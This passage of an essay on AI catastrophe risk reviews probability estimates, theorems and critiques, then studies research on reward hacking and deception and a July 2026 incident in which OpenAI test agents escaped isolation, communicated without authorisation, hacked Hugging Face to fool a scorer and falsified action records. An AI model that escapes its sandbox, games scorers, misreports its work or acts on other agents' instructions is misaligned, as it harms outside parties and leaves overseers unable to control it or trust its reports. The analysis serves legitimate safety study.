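consequential actions by AI × chance that an action is seriously harmful × chance that nobody stops a harmful action and it becomes catastrophic

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Actions a year | Chance that an action is seriously harmful | Chance that a harmful action becomes catastrophic | Harmful actions a year | Expected catastrophes a year |
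|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| Later year | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Between the two years, AI became ten times as reliable and people used it ten times as much. These changes cancel out, so there are a thousand harmful actions in each year. But the risk of catastrophe has risen a thousandfold, because each harmful action is now a thousand times as likely to cause one. Someone who only counted incidents would miss this increase. Perhaps AI mostly wrote reports in the earlier year and ran power grids in the later one. If the later year's risk stayed the same for 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe over that period would be about 5%.

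Capability, autonomy and access affect all of these factors, sometimes in opposite directions:

| | Number of actions | Chance that an action is seriously harmful | Chance that it becomes catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capability | Rises, because AI can do more jobs | Falls for honest mistakes, but rises if the system or its user wants to do harm | Rises if harm gets harder to spot, but falls if defenders use AI well |
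| More autonomy | Rises, because actions don't wait for approval | Rises somewhat, because early mistakes carry through a long task | Rises, because nobody checks first |
| More access | Rises, because there are more tools to use | Rises, because mistakes hit real systems | Rises, because the damage can spread further |

Capability is the only factor with listed effects that could improve safety. A developer might therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe by improving a model without giving it more autonomy or access, but customers pay for better models largely because they can delegate more to them.

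The formula uses averages, which can hide the difference between accidental and deliberate harm. A clumsy mistake is usually easy to notice, whereas a system that meant to do harm would wait until nobody was looking. Deliberate harm could therefore account for very few of the thousand harmful actions but most of the catastrophes. Arguments about extinction mainly concern deliberate harm.

### Carlsmith's estimate

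Carlsmith laid out the argument that AI might take power from humanity in six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
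| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

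Multiplying these gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The incentives premise affects the result less than one might expect:

| Chance of strong incentives | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 80% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 100% | 6.4% |

Companies now spend so much on agents that his 80% for the incentive to build powerful AI systems looks low, but raising it to 100% would add only 1.3 percentage points to the estimated chance of catastrophe. Doubling his 40% for the difficulty of alignment would add 5.1 points. If we raise both of the first two premises to 100%, the first because AI has improved so much since 2021, and leave the last four unchanged, the estimate becomes 9.9%.

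The multiplication also leaves out the risk that would remain if incentives were weak. Carlsmith notes that people might still build such systems out of scientific curiosity. In a shorter version of the argument that doesn't assume strong incentives, he lowers the probability of the alignment premise from 40% to 35%. Since he gives strong incentives an 80% chance, these figures imply that he would put the alignment premise at about 15% if incentives were weak. With the other premises unchanged, the risk would then be about 2.4%, compared with 6.4% if incentives are strong. His numbers are rough, but they suggest that removing the commercial pressure would cut the risk by more than half and still leave a good deal of it.

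Carlsmith calls his estimate unstable. When he put low and high values into every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025 he joined Anthropic, which builds these systems, and said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) he would help design the character of its model Claude.

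Long chains of premises can mislead because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. People also struggle to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith breaks down the ways to avoid a catastrophe instead of asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Eli thinks this makes readers' estimates too low. A world that reaches 2070 without a disaster counts as a success in Carlsmith's calculation, even if the danger is still growing. Carlsmith rightly replies to the general worry about long chains that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

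### The same motives, better odds

In a later essay, Carlsmith said that he had been too vague about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because it helps with so many goals. A system with some reason to seek power would try to seize it only if it also preferred its best plan for doing so to its best plan for behaving well.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She weighs how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful theft is worth 10 to her, minus 2 for the lying and stealing. Getting caught is worth −20 and staying in her job is worth 0. If p is her chance of success, she steals when

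p × (10 − 2) − (1 − p) × 20 > 0

which means when p is above about 71%. With an even chance of success she stays honest. If she becomes so good at hacking that she would succeed nine times out of ten, she takes the money, although she wants exactly the same things as before.

Similarly, an AI system that behaves well while weak might behave badly once strong, even if its goals don't change. Carlsmith adds that a system with very many ways to take power could probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. But people can lower the risk without perfecting a system's motives, just as the employee's company could make theft harder or make her happier at work. Most good human behaviour depends on some mixture of conscience and limited opportunity, and Carlsmith thinks AI safety research has paid too little attention to such mixtures.

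### A theorem about capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that pursues a fixed objective which scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. In the result it proves, such an agent is dangerous only if it is competent.

In one example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain its grid software. The agent scores well when there are few outages and the software passes its simulated tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes reduce outages but greatly increase the danger of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would probably never get a change accepted.

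The theorem compares two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or about what its designer wants. Marklund and colleagues compare it to an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there. The second knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it competently rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues assume the second result is much worse, and call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

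How much would a designer have to tell a perfectly capable agent to keep it above the threshold? The answer, in bits of information about the designer's true preferences, is at least

(1 ÷ a) × [T × log₂(T ÷ B) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T) ÷ (1 − B))]

T is the threshold, on a scale where a perfect outcome scores 1. B is the average score from competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. The most important quantity is a, the *attainability* of an outcome, which is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about that exact outcome if it tried. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

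If T is 0.5 and B is 0.001, the part in square brackets comes to about 4 bits:

| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Certain | 4 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 500 megabytes |
| 1 in a million billion | 500 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. In their example, an outcome is the whole future history of what the agent observes, so describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. That would be feasible, but the agent is very unlikely to be able to reach any particular history. The designer would therefore need to list perhaps millions or billions of safe histories, so that the agent could go down the list until it found one it could reach.

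This depends on a strong assumption, that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. But a person who dislikes blackouts on Mondays doesn't need to specify separately that they dislike them on Tuesdays. Marklund and colleagues offer a second theorem in which outcomes are grouped, and all outcomes in a group are equally good. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because all the outcomes in a group might be attainable or unattainable together. But a group such as "the grid runs normally" covers a huge number of histories, and a capable agent could surely reach at least one of them. The attainability of the group would then be close to 1, and the designer would have to describe only one safe target. The argument therefore depends on whether what people want falls into a few broad groups that an AI can learn or into countless small exceptions,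 which the theorem can't settle.

The designer can also limit the agent's capability. Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent that is penalised for straying from a harmless starting policy. If the harmless policies differ in how well they would really turn out, then however little information the designer can give, some combination of objective and penalty strength will produce a better result than the ignorant agent's. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for drifting away from its pretrained version, or stop reinforcement learning early. The theorem doesn't prove that a developer could find such a combination, and the limits also reduce how useful the system can be.

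Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern training methods produce. But developers usually train a model, freeze its weights and then sell it, and a frozen model isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues say future work should establish when frozen systems are safe, and whether updating the objective during use would avoid the problem. The theorem is therefore weak as a forecast about the models on sale in 2026, but more convincing as a warning against continuing to increase capability while the description of what people want stays the same.

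### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but says defenders of the usual argument about power-seeking AI have mostly shown only that. To conclude that AI would cause a catastrophe, they would also have to show that many AI systems would want so much power, and care so little about everything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

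Misalignment alone doesn't show that an AI system would disempower humans. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it wouldn't be a reason to worry. Defenders of the argument for catastrophe need to show that a system would give almost no weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or would value something else enough to outweigh it.

People who warn of AI catastrophe often cite systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent was scored on how few dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible.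 When Thorstad suggested this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

He also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room with 99 possible final states. If we assign values to the 100 states at random, the best state will be in the room 99 times out of 100. So for most possible sets of values, the agent does better by staying switched on.

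Thorstad has three objections to predicting an AI takeover by counting the states an agent could reach. First, an agent that avoids being shut down isn't necessarily trying to take over the world. Second, the argument implies a silly solution: offer the agent a "Dreamland" with thousands of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. Most agents would go there because it has so many states. If a sensible agent would see through the trick, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. Third, developers don't assign values at random. Thorstad could commit many crimes against an old lady at a road crossing, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

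That last objection is the best, and it also applies to Marklund and colleagues, because they too assume in their first theorem that values are distributed independently across outcomes. Anyone who wants to show that a trained system will seek power has to explain how its training would give it the wrong values.

GPT-4o's answer is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model understood why giving people tumours is wrong, but the model that wrote "let's hack" also understood its task. We also can't infer much from a system's answers in conversation about what it will do with tools after months of reinforcement learning that rewards results. And Thorstad addresses only one route to disaster, in which an AI seeks power. The agent that loosened the grid's safety limits was not seeking power.

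He asks for an argument strong enough to justify the attention governments give to the risk, and he is right that nobody has proved AI will seize power. But proof is a high standard for a precaution. A reader could accept everything he says and still put the chance of AI seizing power at 2%, which would be a very large risk for a technology that companies are trying to deploy everywhere.

### Power that people grant

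Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case against expecting catastrophe in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people worked out how to use them. They argue that making an AI system more capable doesn't automatically give it more power to affect the world, because people and institutions decide what it may control.

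If this is right, a system doesn't need perfect values to be used safely. Engineers can give it only the permissions it needs, monitor it, require approval for dangerous steps and build in automatic cut-offs. They already do this with people and ordinary software, neither of which has perfect values. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, so an agent that loosened safety limits in a trial would not be given control of a power grid.

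Their argument is mostly about the last factor in the formula, the chance that a harmful action becomes catastrophic. They are right that this factor depends at least as much on human choices as on the model.

People may not limit the power they grant. Users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance as they gained experience, and companies that limit their agents can lose customers to those that don't. A good record in small jobs can also mislead people. Carlsmith's employee would have an excellent record until her chance of success passed 71%. And a sufficiently capable system may not need to be granted power. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a security failure, and that companies know how to improve security. But security that contained last year's model may not contain one that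 is better at hacking, so the people limiting its power have to keep improving it.

### Whether better models behave better

Thorstad's critique suggests misbehaviour should fade as models understand people better, while Marklund and colleagues' theorem suggests it should worsen as models get better at pursuing flawed objectives. Recent experiments give some support to each.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks, a behavior called reward hacking, then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this result at AISI with models whose weights are public. They used Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They gave the models hard programming problems with three loopholes,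 one of which let a model pass by ending the program before the tests could run.

In one version, they described the loopholes in the instructions and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings. In another, they left the descriptions out of the instructions and instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

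They then ran several tests for wider misbehaviour on the cheating models, including whether a model would frame a colleague. When the instructions had described the loopholes, the larger Olmo misbehaved more often, in 6.4% of cases against about 4% for the smaller one. When the models had learned about the loopholes from documents, the larger one misbehaved less often, in about 6% of cases against 10% to 13%. The smaller Olmo's worst result came almost entirely from the framing test, which it failed 65% of the time. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model misbehaves, though these are only four models, all much weaker than the best ones in 2026. Comparing them also doesn't show whether each new generation of frontier models cheats more or less than the last.

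Golechha and colleagues also tested a penalty for drifting from the original model, which is close to the limit that Goldilocks' Law recommends. Models trained with a strong penalty misbehaved less in the other tests. But they still cheated on the programming problems, and while cheating they were more likely to write reasoning in which they pretended to solve the problem honestly. A developer who read it might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

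The evidence on deception covers stronger models. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional fields, from clinical medicine to aviation safety. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added a temptation to deceive. For example, an editor might threaten to replace the agent if it missed a deadline, or the agent might learn that people would check only whether the attachments were there. An agent counted as deceptive if it misrepresented something it had clearly been told, which separates deception from ignorance. It might, for instance, report that it had downloaded a file after a tool's output had shown that the file didn't exist.

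Xu and colleagues tested nine models. Four of them, from two companies, show how differently capability can work out:

| Model | Using tools: normal → tempted | Coding: normal → tempted | Long tasks: normal → tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
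| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |

Across nine models, Xu and colleagues found that when tempted, more capable models generally deceived less in tasks with tools but had a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. Opus 5, which is much more capable than Haiku 4.5, deceived about half as often with tools but more than twice as often in coding. DeepSeek's stronger model deceived about as often as its weaker one with tools, but half as often in coding. In long tasks, most models deceived so often when tempted that capability could make little difference.

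Temptation affected the rate of deception far more than capability did, raising it by an average of 42 percentage points. A low rate without temptation didn't guarantee a low rate with it. xAI's Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of ordinary long tasks but in nearly all the tempting ones. Adding more temptations didn't always increase deception. With one temptation, Opus 5 deceived in 59% of a set of tool tasks, but with four it deceived in only 19% and refused in 57%, often with a warning about safety. Apparently the model could recognise a setup that looked like a trap, and was more likely to deceive when given a single ordinary incentive.

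Most of this deception consisted of false reports about work. It wasn't part of a long-term plan, and people had supplied the motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that a growing ability to deceive doesn't show that the wish to deceive arose within the model. But false reports are dangerous whatever their origin, because a hospital or power company that relies on an agent's reports can't stop a harmful action if the agent hides it. An Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, judged all the answers, including those of other Anthropic models. Its verdicts matched those of human volunteers in 97 of the 100 cases they checked.

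### Purposeful errors and random ones

Errors that have no purpose might be less frightening than deception. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, from a research programme run by Anthropic, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors using the formula

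error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the consistent part of a model's error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. *Incoherence* is variance as a share of total error.

They mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared a model's long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were more incoherent, so the pattern isn't only because harder questions take longer.

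Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, their knowledge of where the target was improved faster than their ability to move towards it reliably.

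Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, one kind of catastrophe, an AI takeover, is less likely. A takeover would require many steps that all serve the same purpose, and a system that loses track of that purpose partway through is unlikely to carry one out.

But a rising share of random errors can mislead, because the share can rise even when a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. In an invented example, a small model's error is 0.20, half from bias and half from variance, and a larger model's is 0.08, with 0.02 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Incoherence, the share from variance, rises from 50% to 75%. Random errors are also easier to fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed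 the same. A developer that adds checks and repeated attempts will therefore remove much of the randomness, and most of the remaining error will be consistent. A million copies of a model running at once will all share that bias, while their random errors will happen in different places at different times.

The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will account for most of the models' errors as they improve. The electricity company's agent has that problem. A random error can also be enough if a system has so much access that a single irreversible action could cause a catastrophe.

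### Waymo and the missing disasters

The best evidence that full autonomy can make people safer comes from cars. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but both the difference and the sample are very large. Requiring a human driver in every car, on the principle that a person should always be in control, would therefore lead to more injuries.

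Waymo's success fits the formula. Its software has made harmful actions much rarer, and each car has access to so little that no single crash could be a catastrophe. Driving is also a narrow task, and the company learns about failures quickly because crashes attract attention. A general-purpose agent with a company's passwords lacks all of these advantages.

Even Waymo's record covers mainly ordinary conditions. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. But several cars made the same kind of mistake, as would be expected of cars that share software. Human drivers can each be careless in different ways, whereas one bad update or one successful hacker could affect a whole fleet at once. That has not happened, so the injury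 record has no data on it.

A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If something never happens in n independent trials, we can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. In the later of the two invented years, AI took ten billion actions, each with a one in ten trillion chance of causing a catastrophe. Confirming from the record alone that the rate was no higher than this would take about 30 trillion actions without a catastrophe. At ten billion actions a year, that would take 3,000 years, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

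Ordinary accidents can fall while total expected harm rises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI prevents 8,000 accidental deaths a year but adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100 million people. That risk adds an average of 10,000 deaths a year, 2,000 more than the AI prevents. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that the first ten years will pass without the disaster, and the published record will then show 80,000 lives saved.

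Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster without waiting for one by studying near misses and measuring how often harmful actions get past each safeguard. If each of three safeguards misses one harmful action in a hundred, and they fail independently, then only one in a million gets past all three. This calculation works tolerably well when safeguards fail because of blown fuses or tired inspectors. It can badly underestimate the risk from a capable AI system, because whatever lets the system fool one safeguard may also let it fool the others, in which case the chance of getting past all three is closer to one in a hundred.

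## Design choices behind the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Safeguards can also fail because nobody has switched them on. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It meant the agents to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the main attack. Between those dates, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

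The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to extract a hidden piece of text, which it submits as proof. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Persistence and teamwork

OpenAI trains its models to keep going on long tasks, because a model that gives up easily can't solve hard problems. But some of the training tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, an agent without internet access got a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet. It worked for a long time and tried but failed to break through the restriction. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, on a page that had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working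 on, changed the time and got its reward.

Rewards in episodes like the second one taught the model to look for a forbidden route when the permitted one was blocked. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on. The company says it can't easily check every task at that scale, and that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut.

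OpenAI also trains models to work faster by splitting a big job among several agents, which report to one another through a tool it provides. In rare cases during training, agents that didn't have the tool found other ways to share information, and the rewards reinforced this. OpenAI believes the agents were generalising from their training in teamwork. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

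In July, this habit let agents with separate tasks pool their discoveries for days. It also made them too trusting. One agent stopped because it recognised that its task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. When another agent sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, it resumed as if someone in charge had given permission.

### Measuring full ability

A model that refuses to hack tells a tester little about how well it could. OpenAI therefore turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It also gave the agents simple instructions in place of the ones its customers' agents get, which tell them to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the customer instructions and software cut agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of up to a hundred or more. That is a large effect, but a hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that joined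 the attack is still seven. (Since the agents recruited one another, the true number could have been zero or far more than seven.)

As another safeguard, OpenAI used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning and flag signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

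Leaving the monitors off is harder to defend than turning off the filters. A filter changes the test result when it blocks an agent, but OpenAI could have used monitors that didn't intervene and still measured the models' full ability.

The agents also had very large reasoning budgets, some far larger than OpenAI's customers can use. Large budgets make sense in testing because with a small one, testers can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. But the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the other agents.

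### Tasks with no way out

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Impossibility may not explain the whole gap, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find each other.

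Difficult tasks are useful because easy ones can't distinguish between the best models. But ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve with the specified vulnerability, and OpenAI gave the agents no acceptable way to report that a task was impossible. An agent that correctly reached that conclusion would get the same failing result as one that hadn't tried.

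OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That exact sequence may have been rare, but the conditions behind it were not. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, calls the testing "totally normal". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic soon said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Any developer that gives a persistent model a hard test and a large budget should expect something similar.

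### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Nobody could have listed in advance every flaw that the agents would use, since some were unknown even to the makers of the software. But OpenAI had seen the same kind of behaviour weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages | None at the time |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the messages or grasp their importance |
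| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and staff find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI repairs the flaws it has found and restarts the tests on 7 July |

On 8 July, the agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had treated the earlier episode as a security flaw and fixed it, but hadn't changed the models that looked for such flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had been in training while the earlier messages and internet access were available, so it could have learned the habit then.

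Months before the attack, two employees also warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives' answer is an example of the pressure that the race models describe. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures as a result of their warning.

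METR had also assessed agents inside OpenAI and three other developers in February and March. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs outside its developer's control, but couldn't make these deployments robust against shutdown attempts.

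A designer in early 2026 could therefore have foreseen this kind of failure, though not how or when it would happen. After 27 June, OpenAI no longer needed to predict the behaviour, because its own staff had traced it to this test. The company now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the records of about 1,300 agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 agents active in the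 exchange while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. Early reports said that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

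The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person to ask for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

Some agents also learned to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all apparently small experiments. The agents falsified entries to deceive the scorer and very rarely wrote about deceiving people, but incident investigators depend on the same records.

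OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, who had proposed close versions of six in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself contributed. Much of the report is embarrassing for OpenAI, so a commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, goes too far in saying that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The limits matter more for understanding causes, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

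The claim that training in persistence and teamwork produced the behaviour rests on OpenAI's own account. It is plausible, but the fact that the behaviour became more frequent during training doesn't prove it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like investigators to repeat training with parts of the data removed and see whether the behaviour disappears.

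### Misalignment, reward or carelessness

The agents had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, and they discussed that rule at length while trying to get round it, according to later reports. Those reports don't support the view of Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, that the system had not gone rogue. He told Stokel-Walker, "It was asked to do something, and it did it," but he was speaking the day after OpenAI's announcement, before the reports came out.

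A better version of his view is that the agents did what training had rewarded. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus takes roughly this line in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), where he says that the agents do what their programming tells them and blames the management. OpenAI's training records and the concentration on unsolved tasks both fit this reading. It is harder to explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others, since an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. Training in teamwork could explain it, but that would mean training had rewarded a willingness to help other agents that was general enough to include helping them attack a company.

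That is misalignment in the ordinary sense, since the agents were pursuing something their developer didn't intend. OpenAI also calls it misalignment. The disagreement is about how far the problem extends beyond test scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic, which he says it isn't. The agents were willing to continue after recognising that the attack was wrong, which supports his view. But the customer instructions had a large effect, and the agents made almost no plans to deceive people, which suggests a narrower problem.

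In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar blames failures of basic engineering. He points out that a system under audit should never be able to alter the audit log, and that companies routinely watch the network traffic of machines like these. The missing monitors, the decision not to stop the June run and the employees' emails all support his view.

Poor security explains why nobody stopped the agents, but it doesn't explain why they tried to get out. An agent that reported an impossible task and stopped would have been harmless even in a badly guarded environment. Good monitoring could also have ended the agents' attempt early. OpenAI needed to get only the agents' behavior or the monitoring right, and it could have fixed the monitoring much sooner than it could have changed what its models had learned.

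### The price of removing the causes

Suppose a customer gives an agent 100 tasks, of which 60 are quick, 20 take more than ten hours and 20 are impossible. An agent that always stops after ten hours won't spend days looking for a way round the impossible tasks, but it will also fail the 20 long ones, which are probably those the customer most wanted help with. An agent could avoid this if it could tell long tasks from impossible ones, but that is difficult even for people. OpenAI knows that no model had solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, but it doesn't know that they are all impossible.

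Teamwork involves a similar trade-off, because an agent that ignores other agents can't share a large job with them. Monitoring, by contrast, doesn't have to make the model less capable, though it uses computing power and staff time, and false alarms interrupt research.

OpenAI's changes are mostly meant to keep the useful traits and add judgement about when to stop. OpenAI now rewards models more in training for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is teaching agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. It has isolated its test environments more strictly and requires monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

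These monitors depend on models writing down what they are doing, so OpenAI will have to avoid training models to disguise their plans, which happened with the model that wrote "let's hack".

The company also locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. By the end of September, it had said that it wouldn't release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). So a developer in a close race can slow down, at least after a public embarrassment. (Amodei used the incident to argue that the whole industry should.)

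### Why the damage was small

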